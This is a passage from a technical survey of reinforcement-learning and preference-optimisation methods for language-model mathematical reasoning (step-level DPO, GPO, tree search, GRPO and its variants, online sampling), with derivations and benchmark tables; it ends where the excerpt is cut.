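Here $h_i$ is the solution before step $s_i$, and the reference model is the fine-tuned one. The objective is imitation with a weight on each step, known in reinforcement learning as advantage-weighted learning. The best policy under this objective multiplies each step's original probability by $e^{A/\beta}$ and rescales, just as DPO's best policy does with the reward of a whole solution. Suppose the correct product in the pencil problem has an advantage of 0.25 and the wrong one −0.625. With $\beta = 0.5$ their weights are 1.65 and 0.29, so the correct product counts almost six times as much. Plain imitation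 of correct solutions would give Betty's pointless doubling the same weight as any other step.

The practical method departs from the theorem in two ways. The theorem requires both steps in a pair to follow the same opening, but the published algorithm pairs the cut solution with a complete correct one that may begin differently. The theorem also treats the choice between steps as random, with probabilities that depend on the difference in advantage, while the algorithm always rejects the lowest-value step. The theorem therefore explains why advantages are a sensible signal, but it does not guarantee the outcome of training.

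The advantages must also be accurate. If a model always recovers from a spurious step on its training problems, the step gets a high value from rollouts and training keeps it. Setlur and colleagues demonstrated a related failure on star-shaped graphs, where only the first move out of the centre is hard to predict. Per-step DPO sharply reduced test error when it started from a lightly trained model. When it started from one that had memorised its training graphs, the memorised move already had a high value, and the method did no better than further fine-tuning.

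### Resuming from a critical step

In *GPO*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2025) prove a corresponding theorem for pairs of steps ranked by advantage. GPO uses four rollouts per step to find the step with the highest advantage in a solution, then generates new continuations from there. The DPO version pairs a correct continuation with an incorrect one. Both follow the same high-advantage step, so the model learns only what to do after it. The theorem again describes an idealised version, since it compares single steps instead of complete continuations.

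The starting model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1, was much stronger than the models in the earlier experiments. The table gives accuracy on 500 MATH problems, on which the starting model scored 71.6%. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) is a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

| Training method | Ordinary version | With GPO |
|---|---|---|
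| PPO | 79.6% | 87.8% |
| DPO | 82.4% | 86.8% |
| KTO | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| ORPO | 75.2% | 78.2% |
| SimPO | 72.2% | 74.0% |

GPO improved the three-run average of all five methods on all seven benchmarks. Some of the gains are small, and on each of the two AIME sets one problem is worth 3.3 points. In the most informative test, PPO restarted from a random step instead of the critical one and reached 79.9% on MATH, almost the same as with no restarts, so the benefit came from choosing the right place to restart. Unlike with Self-Explore, more rollouts generally helped, up to about 12 per step.

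Yu and colleagues also asked 50 students to pick the most critical step in each of five solutions from four options. Depending on the solution, between 44% and 88% of the students picked the step GPO had selected, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

### Pairs from a search tree

Monte Carlo tree search spreads the sampling over many alternative steps instead of the steps of one solution. It builds a tree in which each node is a partial solution and each branch is a possible next step, by repeating four operations:

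1. Selection: starting from the problem, follow the branch with the highest score until reaching the edge of the tree.
2. Expansion: sample several possible next steps there.
3. Evaluation: check the answer of a finished solution, or estimate the value of an unfinished one with a trained value model.
4. Backup: update the average value of every node on the path.

The selection score is

$$Q(h,s) + c\,\pi_\theta(s \mid x,h)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(h)}}{1+N(h,s)}$$

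where $Q$ is the branch's average value so far, $N$ counts visits and $c$ is a constant. The first term favours steps that have worked well, and the second favours likely steps that the search has seldom tried. Branches from the same node share an opening, so they supply step pairs directly. *CPL* cites Xie and colleagues, who in 2024 used such trees to collect new preference data over repeated rounds. Their loss was still ordinary DPO, which ignores how much better one branch is than the other.

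Step-APO, the training method in CPL, puts that difference into the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\beta(r_w - r_l) - (V_w - V_l)\big)$$

Here $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the changes in the two steps' log-probabilities relative to the reference model, and $V_w$ and $V_l$ are the values after each step, from −1 for certain failure to 1 for certain success. The difference $V_w - V_l$ acts as a margin. At the start of training, the update has a weight of $0.5\beta$ if the two values are equal and $0.67\beta$ if they differ by 0.7, a typical gap. With a larger gap, the model must also increase $r_w - r_l$ further before the update fades.

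CPL searches over the steps of a plan and writes out the solution only in the last step. It used 200 passes through the tree per problem in the first round and 100 in the second. The comparison below uses DeepSeekMath-7B trained on data from the first round's trees.

| Method | MATH | GSM8K | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on correct solutions | 36.3% | 63.8% | 42.7% | 28.8% |
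| Then DPO on whole solutions | 37.7% | 69.3% | 43.9% | 24.2% |
| Then DPO on steps | 37.9% | 69.8% | 42.7% | 25.3% |
| Then Step-APO | 40.6% | 71.1% | 48.8% | 31.3% |

A second round raised Step-APO to 41.6% on MATH and 73.8% on GSM8K. The paper credits the value differences with directing training to critical steps. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't include a version with the same margin for every pair, so part of the gain might come from a stronger training signal on all pairs. HumanEval and GPQA have only 164 and 198 questions here, too few to measure transfer reliably.

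Liao, Chu and Wang (2024), in *TPO*, train on a ranked list of solutions from a branching tree instead of picking out pairs. Each problem has ten solutions with scores $v_i$, and the loss compares every two with different scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{v_i > v_j} \lambda_{ij}\log\sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

In this loss, $r_i$ is DPO's implicit reward, and the weight $\lambda_{ij}$ grows with the difference in scores and with the distance between the two solutions in the model's current ranking. TPO also multiplies the contribution of each pair of corresponding steps by one plus their similarity in meaning. The scores came from ChatGPT, which was given a correct solution for reference, so TPO as tested is not pure self-training.

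TPO raised the average of Qwen2-7B-Instruct on four mathematics benchmarks from 45.2% to 54.4%, while DPO raised it to 50.9%. Removing the ranking from TPO lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, while removing the step weights lowered it by only 0.4, so TPO's advantage over DPO may come largely from using ten solutions per problem. TPO also reduced accuracy on HumanEval from 75.0% to 65.9%, a larger drop than DPO caused.

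### Process reward models

Once trained, a process reward model can replace rollouts. Its training data usually come from people or from rollouts, but *Full-Step-DPO* takes less work by sampling 32 solutions per problem and giving every step the grade of its solution's final answer. These labels are crude, since a sound opening is marked bad if the solution later fails. But each solution is also one rollout from each of its openings, so a model trained to predict the labels across many solutions learns roughly how often similar openings lead to correct answers, which is their value. Building the data took 8.5 hours of GPU time. Extra rollouts per step changed accuracy by only about one point when the model picked the best of 15 solutions.

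Full-Step-DPO then weights the gradient of every step by its score $\rho_i$, between 0 and 1:

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\gamma \rho_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma \rho_j}} \;\text{ in chosen solutions}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{-\gamma \rho_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma \rho_j}} \;\text{ in rejected ones}$$

High-scoring steps in chosen solutions get the strongest push up, and low-scoring steps in rejected solutions get the strongest push down. But with the published setting of $\gamma = 0.5$, no step can have more than 1.65 times the weight of another in the same solution. If the four steps of the pencil solution score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, their weights are 0.20, 0.20, 0.29 and 0.30. The weights also add up to 1, so a long solution no longer gets a larger total push than a short one. This may partly explain why the method stayed stable in experiments where plain DPO collapsed.

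Across four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Full-Step-DPO improved scores by 1.5 to 2.4 points on MATH and 1.0 to 3.7 on GSM8K. The reward model was trained on solutions from Qwen2-7B, not from the other three models. The Qwen2 model gained the least, with 1.5 points on MATH and 1.0 on GSM8K.

Step-KTO labels each step good or bad and applies KTO's loss to the change in that step's log-probability, so it doesn't need pairs of alternative steps from the same point. The evidence on combining KTO with step labels is mixed. Hwang and colleagues found that KTO worked better on their first-pit data than on whole solutions, but in *PRO-Step* KTO did worse than imitating the good steps.

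Liu and colleagues conclude that process reward models are often better at selecting answers than models that grade only whole solutions, but that their advantage in online reinforcement learning is unclear, partly because policies learn to exploit the reward models' errors. Training on a fixed set of preference pairs gives the policy less opportunity to exploit these errors.

### Cutting the cost of step labels

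Labelling 10,000 problems with ten 8-step solutions each takes 800,000 rollouts, even with only one rollout per step, according to *SAPO* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). A binary search for the first error needs only three or four tests for a ten-step solution, because it tests the middle and then repeats the search in the half that must contain the error. SAPO tests only two positions. A process reward model scores every step, and the step with the largest fall in score is the suspected error. The policy then runs rollouts from just before and just after that step, and the results correct the reward model's labels. SAPO used a half to a third of the computation and time of testing every step, and also beat binary search.

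The corrected reward model ranks whole solutions, and the policy trains with ORPO on the resulting pairs. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K after three rounds of SAPO.

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated fine-tuning on correct solutions | 40.8% | 29.0% | 48.7% |
| DPO with NLL (Pang and colleagues' method) | 41.6% | 29.3% | 45.4% |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 46.2% | 26.5% | 44.7% |
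| SAPO | 41.6% | 34.2% | 49.7% |

SAPO clearly helped the Llama model, but GRPO did much better than SAPO on Qwen. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, SAPO beat DPO with NLL by half a point or less on all three models, so the step labels added almost nothing there.

### Which gains survive an equal sampling budget?

Most of these comparisons give the step-level method more samples than the whole-solution method. The tree-search experiment in *CPL* comes closest to a fair test, because all three preference methods used the same trees. Dividing solutions into steps gained 0.2 points on MATH and 0.5 on GSM8K, both well within sampling error. Adding the value differences gained another 2.7 points on MATH, too many to attribute to the choice of test questions. The estimated values therefore seem to matter more than the step format. Even this test favours search, since whole-solution DPO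 doesn't need a tree and could have used the same computation on more problems.

Some of the gain from per-step DPO would probably remain after accounting for the extra sampling. If five rollouts start from each point in a five-step solution, labelling eight wrong solutions takes about as much sampling as writing 80 complete ones. Setlur and colleagues had already sampled 100 solutions per problem for the correct-only method, so going from a twofold to an eightfold gain may have taken less than twice the sampling. Sampling more whole solutions instead would be unlikely to match that gain, because adding correct ones had stopped helping and ordinary DPO on wrong ones had not helped at all. A similar argument applies to Self-Explore, whose baseline also used 100 samples per problem.

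The case for GPO is less certain. It took about 1.9 times as long as ordinary PPO, and preparing preference data took 1.8 times as long with it, but Yu and colleagues report no ordinary run with that much extra computation. Their comparison with random restarts rules out the explanation that restarting from any step works as well, but random restarts also use less computation because they skip the rollouts that GPO uses to choose a step.

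Full-Step-DPO requires the least sampling because its labels come from solutions that any preference method would need. Its lead over Step-DPO is correspondingly small on the two stronger models, at 0.3 and 0.5 points on MATH and 1.3 and 0.9 points on GSM8K.

Computation becomes a bigger problem with long solutions, since eight rollouts from every step of a 100-step solution take as much computation as 396 complete solutions. Yu and colleagues reduce this by treating several steps as one. On a set of difficult long-context problems, GPO with grouped steps reached 36.0%, about 7 points above DPO, though again there was no baseline with the same computation.

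## Learning from groups: GRPO and what each method maximises

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) samples a group of solutions to one problem, compares each solution's reward with the group average, and makes above-average solutions more likely and below-average ones less likely. It needs no extra rollouts or preference pairs.

### The GRPO objective

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO as a cheaper version of PPO. PPO trains a second network to predict the reward to expect at each point in a solution. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. With $G$ solutions and rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of solution $i$ is

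$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

In the pencil problem, two of the eight solutions earn 1 and six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$, so each correct solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Scoring wrong solutions −1 instead of 0 would give the same advantages.

Every token in a solution receives that solution's advantage. The policy maximises

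$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big[\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big]$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it, and $D_{i,t}$ is a KL penalty. The original experiment sampled 64 solutions per question, set $\beta$ to 0.04 and made one update per batch of samples. Its rewards came from a trained reward model, whereas most later work on reasoning uses an answer checker.

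### Clipping and the KL term

Clipping matters only when training makes several updates on the same samples, because every ratio $\rho$ starts at 1. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the objective stops raising the probability of a token in a correct solution once it has risen by 20%, and stops lowering the probability of a token in a wrong solution once it has fallen by 20%. If a token in a correct solution becomes less likely, the objective still pushes its probability back up, a protection against likelihood displacement that DPO lacks.

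Limiting the probability ratio restricts rare tokens most. *DAPO* (2025) notes that a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012 before clipping takes effect, while a token at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which it can never reach. In its experiments, the tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2. *DAPO* therefore raises the upper limit on the ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. At those limits, a token needs roughly 16 batches to rise from 0.01 to 0.5 instead of 22. The change kept the policy's entropy higher.

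The KL term estimates the divergence from the reference model one token at a time:

$$D_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

Both probabilities are for the token the model generated. The estimate is never negative, and its average over the policy's own samples equals the true divergence.

Many later versions of GRPO drop this term. *DAPO* drops it because a model learning to write long chains of thought has to move far from its starting point. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) adds that the penalty was designed to keep a policy close to the text on which its reward model is accurate, whereas a rule-based checker's accuracy is not limited to such text. This argument is weaker for model-based verifiers, which policies have learned to exploit. Removing the term also saves the memory and computation that the reference model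 needs.

### The dispute over length and difficulty

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* argues that two of the divisions in GRPO distort training. One is the division by the solution's length $|y_i|$, which spreads the same total penalty over more tokens when a wrong solution is longer. A wrong pencil solution of 50 tokens gets a push of −0.0115 per token, and one of 200 tokens gets −0.0029. Rewards for correct solutions are divided the same way, so the model learns to prefer longer wrong solutions and shorter correct ones.

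The paper's alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), divides by a constant instead of by length and drops the division by the standard deviation. In a test on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, solutions kept getting longer under GRPO after the reward had almost stopped rising. Dr. GRPO prevented this and made wrong answers on the test sets much shorter. Some of the growth in length came from the loss, although researchers had often taken it as a sign that a model was learning to think for longer. All five open-source versions of PPO examined in the paper also divided by length.

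*DAPO* divides the summed token losses by the total number of tokens in the group, so that every token has equal weight. It makes this change because long, repetitive text had not been penalised effectively and the model had learned too little from long, good solutions. The paper added this and its other changes to GRPO one at a time, using a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

| Change, in the order added | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
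|---|---|
| GRPO | 30% |
| Ignore solutions cut off at the length limit | 36% |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38% |
| Gradually penalise solutions near the length limit | 41% |
| Give every token equal weight | 42% |
| Replace groups that are all correct or all wrong | 50% |

Equal token weights added only one point but also made training more stable. The largest gain came from dynamic sampling, which keeps drawing problems until the batch is filled with ones that have both correct and incorrect sampled answers. This takes more samples per update, but *DAPO* reports that training reached the same accuracy sooner. Each gain may depend on the changes made before it, so the table doesn't show which change matters most.

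*DAPO* keeps the division by the standard deviation that Dr. GRPO removes. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out exactly what this division does. Let $\bar{s}_+$ be the average gradient of the log-probability over the correct solutions in a group, and $\bar{s}_-$ the average over the wrong ones. Leaving aside clipping, the KL term and the division by length, the GRPO update for a group with $k$ correct solutions is

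$$\sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Without dividing by $\sigma$, the factor is $\sigma^2$. A group with one correct solution in eight gets a factor of 0.33 under GRPO and 0.11 without the division, while an evenly split group gets 0.50 and 0.25. GRPO therefore gives lopsided groups more weight relative to evenly split ones, though evenly split groups still have the largest factor.

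*When Right Meets Wrong* (Li, Lan and Qi, 2026) rewrites the objective as a sum over every pair of a correct and a wrong solution. The pencil problem has 12 such pairs, each weighted 0.433/12, or about 0.036. GRPO therefore makes the same comparisons as DPO on all 12 pairs, but gives every pair for a problem the same weight.

### What each method maximises

Davis and Recht show that, with rewards of 1 and 0, several seemingly different methods each increase the average over problems of some function $h$ of the pass rate $p$. The gradient of $h(p)$ is $h'(p)\,\nabla p$, so the methods differ only in the weight $h'(p)$ they give to improving the pass rate on each problem.

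A plain policy gradient follows $\nabla p$ on average, so it maximises $p$ itself. Rejection sampling averaged per problem divides by the number of correct solutions instead of the number of samples. The average gradient of a correct solution is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\middle|\, y \text{ correct}\right] = \frac{\nabla p}{p} = \nabla\log p$$

so this method approximately maximises $\log p$. The match is inexact because a problem contributes nothing when none of its samples are correct. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which approaches $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ in large groups. Its weight is then $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$.

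| Method | Function | Weight at $p=0.1$ | Weight at $p=0.5$ | Weight at $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling, averaged per problem | About $\log p$ | 10 | 2 | 1.1 |
| GRPO | About $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ | 3.3 | 2 | 3.3 |
| DPO, first update, 2 samples per problem | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DPO, first update, 8 samples per problem | Between $p$ and log-odds | 3.2 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
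| DPO, first update, many samples per problem | Log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 5.6 | 2 | 5.6 |

The DPO weights are in units of $\beta$ and assume one pair per mixed problem. Only comparisons within a row are meaningful, because changing the learning rate can rescale a whole row.

Suppose training could raise the pass rate either from 0.1 to 0.15 on one problem or from 0.5 to 0.55 on another. The plain policy gradient gives the two improvements equal weight. GRPO gives the improvement on the harder problem about 1.5 times as much weight as the other, and rejection sampling gives it about 4 times as much.

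A large weight can still produce a small update, because $\nabla p$ is usually small for very hard and very easy problems. Bay and Yearick study a simplified policy in which each problem has its own single parameter and $\nabla p$ equals $p(1-p)$. At a pass rate of 0.1, the update has size 0.09 under the plain policy gradient, 0.3 under GRPO and 0.9 when maximising $\log p$. At 0.5, the sizes are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.5.

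In a simulation, GRPO was run with eight samples per problem on 6,000 problems whose starting pass rates came from real mathematics data. The hardest quarter reached an average pass rate of 0.99 with division by the standard deviation and 0.88 without it. These results show a difference in learning speed, but the simulation leaves out any effect that learning one problem has on others, so they can't show which version would make a language model better at new problems.

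Davis and Recht expect the best choice among these functions to depend on the task, and see no reason to prefer any other function to $p$ itself. For a single problem, raising one of them raises all the others. A model flexible enough to solve every training problem perfectly would reach the same optimum under each. The choice matters when problems compete or when training stops early, and its practical effects are then hard to predict. Davis and Recht compare it to choosing between two standard classification losses, which usually give similar classifiers when there is enough data.

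### Where DPO fits

The DPO weights in the table follow from a short derivation. At the first update, every pair has the same weight, $\beta/2$. Suppose that the model samples $n$ solutions per problem and that training uses one randomly chosen pair from each mixed problem. The chosen solution is then a random correct one, whose gradient averages $\nabla p/p$. The rejected solution is a random wrong one. Wrong solutions have a total probability of $1-p$, so its gradient averages $\nabla\log(1-p) = -\nabla p/(1-p)$. The average difference is

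$$\frac{\nabla p}{p} + \frac{\nabla p}{1-p} = \frac{\nabla p}{p(1-p)}$$

A problem contributes only if it is mixed, which has probability $1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$. The expected update is therefore

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1 - p^n - (1-p)^n}{p(1-p)}\,\nabla p$$

With two samples, a problem is mixed with probability $2p(1-p)$, which cancels the denominator and leaves $\beta\nabla p$, or gradient ascent on the pass rate. With many samples, nearly every problem is mixed and the weight approaches $1/(p(1-p))$, the derivative of the log-odds. *Prompts Live on an Arc* (2026) uses the same average difference to show that GRPO maximises $p$ when it doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

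The number of pairs per problem also changes what DPO maximises. If training uses every possible pair, a problem with $m$ correct solutions contributes $m(n-m)$ pairs, or $n(n-1)p(1-p)$ on average. This again cancels the denominator, so the first update simply ascends the pass rate for any number of samples. Using a fixed number of pairs per mixed problem, which is close to what Pang and colleagues did, moves the objective towards the log-odds. The derivation does not hold if pairs are chosen by length or difficulty, because the two solutions are then no longer random samples from the correct and wrong ones.

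After the first update, DPO no longer follows the gradient of any fixed function of $p$. The pairs still come from the original model, and the average log-probability gradient of that model's correct solutions equals $\nabla\log p$ only while the policy is unchanged. The pairs also stop having equal weights, because each weight depends on how far training has separated the pair's two solutions. A small enough first update raises the pass rate on average, but later updates are not guaranteed to, so likelihood displacement can occur.

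Some versions of GRPO also reuse samples for several updates, but they reweight each token by $\rho$, clip the ratios and soon draw new samples. Online DPO is closer to this than standard DPO because it refreshes its pairs as the policy changes. *ReNCE* (2026) describes the evidence comparing online DPO with GRPO as inconclusive.

### Two samples against sixteen

GRPO and DPO are nearly the same in groups of two. If one solution is correct and the other wrong, the mean reward is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the advantages are +1 and −1. The update is half the difference between the two gradients, which is the same as DPO's first update on that pair apart from the factor $\beta$. This connection led Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, to test GRPO with two samples per problem, which researchers had considered too few for a reliable average. They report that it matched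 GRPO with sixteen samples while using an eighth of the rollouts and cutting training time by more than 70%.

The two-sample and sixteen-sample versions also maximise different functions. With two samples, GRPO maximises the plain pass rate, because every pair with one correct and one incorrect answer has the same standard deviation, so dividing by it doesn't change the balance between problems. With sixteen, the weight on a very hard problem approaches $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9. Accuracy hardly changed between the two versions, which fits Davis and Recht's view that the choice of function isn't decisive.

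A single pair gives a noisy estimate, but each update averages over many problems, which probably explains why so few samples can be enough. The result may not extend to very hard problems, because training with an eighth of the rollouts produces about an eighth as many rare successes. At a pass rate of 0.01, sixteen samples include a success about 15% of the time, and two samples only about 2%.

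### Giving hard problems more weight

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that $\log p$ is the right function to maximise. Supervised learning usually maximises the log-probability of the correct answer, and the paper applies the same principle to the total probability of all solutions that reach it. Its method, MaxRL, builds on the expansion

$$\nabla\log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

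A plain policy gradient keeps only the first term, pass@1. MaxRL averages the gradients of the correct solutions among $N$ samples, which in expectation gives the first $N$ terms. More samples therefore bring MaxRL's objective closer to $\log p$, whereas in a plain policy gradient they only reduce the noise.

MaxRL changes one line of GRPO by dividing by the mean reward instead of the standard deviation. In the pencil problem, the advantages become +3 and −1. If six of the eight solutions were correct, they would be +0.33 and −1, compared with +0.58 and −1.73 under GRPO. Easy problems therefore have less influence than hard ones, whereas GRPO gives a problem with six correct solutions as much weight as one with two. With two samples, the advantages are again +1 and −1, and MaxRL is identical to GRPO.

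The paper trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 samples per problem. On four benchmarks, MaxRL's accuracy with one attempt was similar to or better than GRPO's. With many attempts, MaxRL beat both GRPO and the original model in seven of eight comparisons. Given a perfect verifier to pick out correct solutions, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to do equally well.

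A much smaller model, trained on GSM8K for 50 passes through the data, improved more slowly at first with MaxRL than with GRPO. GRPO peaked after about 10 passes, and MaxRL overtook it after about 30. Which method looks better may therefore depend on how long the model is trained.

These results are the best evidence here that the choice of function can matter, although the language models were small. The extra weight on hard problems is also a drawback when the verifier makes mistakes. If one solution in sixteen passes, its advantage is 15 under MaxRL and 3.9 under GRPO, even if it is a false positive. The experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show how often false positives occurred.

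### Credit for shared openings

GRPO gives all of a solution's tokens the same advantage. Sullivan and Koller (2026) show in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* that it still partly solves the credit-assignment problem when solutions share an opening word for word.

Suppose the six pencil solutions that open with 14 × 12 = 168 word that step identically. Two are correct and four are wrong, so the pushes on that opening add up to $2 \times 1.73 - 4 \times 0.58 \approx 1.15$, and the opening becomes more likely. The total would be the same if the opening received the six solutions' average reward, 0.33, and therefore an advantage of $(0.33 - 0.25)/0.433 \approx 0.19$ in each solution. GRPO thus estimates the value of shared openings without extra rollouts, much as Full-Step-DPO's reward model does.

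The proof assumes one update per batch and *DAPO*'s equal token weights. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and groups of six solutions, at least some solutions shared an opening in all but 12 of about 6,700 groups. But the shared opening can be only a few words long, and everything after the solutions diverge is still scored only by the final grade. The estimates also rest on very few samples compared with the eight or more rollouts per step that some search methods use. *DeepSeekMath* had earlier found that GRPO worked better with explicit step scores from a process reward model than with a score for the final answer alone.

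Sullivan and Koller criticise GRPO because its total adjustment to a shared opening grows with the number of solutions that contain it. If an opening leads to one excellent solution and several poor ones, the combined penalty can make the excellent one less likely too. Their λ-GRPO divides each token's contribution by the number of solutions that share it. It had higher average accuracy than GRPO in three of four comparisons on models with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, though the standard errors on individual benchmarks reached 9 points.

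Whether this is a flaw is debatable. Common openings affect the pass rate more than rare ones, so an accurate gradient of the pass rate should give them more weight. Dividing by the count may help the model explore, but the update then no longer follows that gradient.

### Combining groups with pairs

*AMIR-GRPO* (Yari and Koto, 2026) adds a DPO loss to GRPO. The loss covers every pair of solutions in the group whose rewards differ by more than a set margin, using log-probabilities averaged over each solution's length. Yari and Koto trained three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K, with eight samples per problem. Accuracy on GSM8K differed from GRPO's by only 0.2 points in either direction. It was 1.3 to 2.1 points higher than GRPO's on AIME 2025 and 1.9 to 5.6 points higher on AMC 2023, another competition, but these test sets are small.

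Yari and Koto argue that GRPO wastes information by reducing the many pairs to one number per solution. But Li and colleagues' rewriting shows that GRPO already sums over all the pairs when rewards are right-or-wrong. The gains more likely come from how the added loss weights the pairs. It concentrates on those the policy has not yet separated, and it measures changes against a reference model. The rewards also included format and calibrated confidence, so some pairs compared two correct solutions.

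Li and colleagues make the comparison more direct. During training, their method adds the group's wrong solutions to the prompt when it computes the probability of a correct solution, and adds the correct solutions when it computes the probability of a wrong one. At test time, the prompt contains only the problem. The method improved two small models by 0.3 to 1.9 points.

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, arrange the solutions to a problem in a preference graph, in which an arrow runs from each solution to every worse one. Solutions with equal grades have no arrow between them. Let $s_i$ be $\beta$ times the change in solution $i$'s log-probability relative to the reference model. The loss for a solution is

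$$-\log\frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + \sum_{j \text{ worse than } i} e^{s_j}}$$

and training averages it over all solutions that beat at least one other. Each correct pencil solution competes with all six wrong ones at once, but not with the other correct one. With one correct and one wrong solution, the loss is the same as DPO's.

Liu and colleagues compared this with GRPO and DPO, sampling eight solutions per problem from the current policy. DPO used only the best and worst of the eight. They used one 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for the mathematics tests and another for APPS, the programming test.

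| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | DPO | Preference graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 80.9% | 85.6% | 87.1% | 92.4% |
| MATH-500 | 32.8% | 84.0% | 82.7% | 87.4% |
| APPS | 44.2% | 68.7% | 68.4% | 72.9% |

The starting scores on mathematics are surprisingly low, since Hiss and colleagues' much smaller Qwen3 model scored higher on GSM8K before any additional training. The test settings probably lowered the scores, for example by cutting off long answers, so some of the improvement under every method may come from the model learning to finish before the cutoff.

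With right-or-wrong grades, the graph has only two levels, and the lead over DPO on mathematics may come largely from using all eight solutions instead of two. Graphs are more useful on APPS, where programs can pass some tests and fail others. The trained model beat the untrained one by 17 points on problems whose samples fell into two levels and by 36 points on those with four or more.

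## Repeating the loop: fresh samples, diminishing gains and loss of variety

Each update changes the policy, so the solutions it trains on gradually become less like the ones it would now generate. Training for more than one round requires a rule for when to draw new samples, a choice between starting each round from the latest model or the original, and a reference model.

In Singh and colleagues' experiments, restarting from the original model protected its other abilities, but most preference methods continue from the latest model. Many, including Pang and colleagues' method, also use the latest model as the new reference, which lets the policy move further from the original. With right-or-wrong rewards, each round's best policy multiplies the odds of being correct by $e^{1/\beta}$, so $R$ rounds multiply them by $e^{R/\beta}$, the same as one round with penalty weight $\beta/R$. With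 $\beta = 1$, the pass rate on the pencil problem rises from 0.25 to 0.48, 0.71 and then 0.87 over three rounds.

### How fresh the samples need to be

*Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NuminaMath problems and varied how often the sampling model received the latest weights. For each problem, the DPO runs paired one random correct solution with one random wrong one, and skipped the problem if either was missing. With a batch size of 64, a run that refreshed the sampling model every 100 updates trained on about 6,400 batch entries between refreshes.

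| Method | Sampling model synchronised | Math500 | NuminaMath test set | AMC 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 47.4% | 33.9% | 23.7% |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7% | 36.4% | 28.8% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 updates | 58.9% | 39.3% | 35.1% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Online DPO | Every update | 58.7% | 39.6% | 32.9% |
| GRPO | Every update | 58.1% | 38.8% | 33.6% |

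Refreshing the samples raised Math500 scores by 3.5 to 5.2 points over offline DPO. Refreshing them more often than every 100 updates brought no measurable further gain, and the scores in the last four rows are too close to rank. Synchronising less often also lets the sampling model generate all the solutions for an interval in parallel while training continues.

The mathematics runs don't isolate the effect of fresh samples, because the semi-online and online DPO runs also replaced the reference model, while the offline run kept the original. A parallel experiment on chatbot requests, with replies scored by a reward model, kept the original reference model in every run. The win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of chatbot replies judged by GPT-4, was 53.2% with offline DPO, 81.6% with synchronisation every 10 updates and 83.1% with synchronisation every update. Fresh samples therefore seem to help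 even when the reference model stays the same, at least for chat.

Lanchantin and colleagues found that using every pair of correct and wrong solutions, adding the GRPO loss, or adding the NLL term to DPO made no noticeable difference on mathematics. They explain the NLL result by noting that chosen solutions lost little probability in their runs, so there was little displacement to prevent.

### Why old pairs lose value

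Suppose that on the pencil problem, the policy at first subtracts 23 instead of 115 in a quarter of its solutions, and training reduces this to 1%. Eliminating the mistake could then raise the pass rate by only about one point. But two of the six wrong solutions in the stored data contain it, so it still appears in a third of the pairs. If another mistake has meanwhile grown from 2% to 15% of solutions, the stored data may contain no example of it.

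DPO partly corrects for this by giving less weight to pairs that the policy already separates well, but it can't supply pairs for mistakes the policy has only recently begun to make. Further lowering the probability of a solution that has become very unlikely can also disturb the probability of text it shares with correct solutions, without improving accuracy.

### Instabilities in online training

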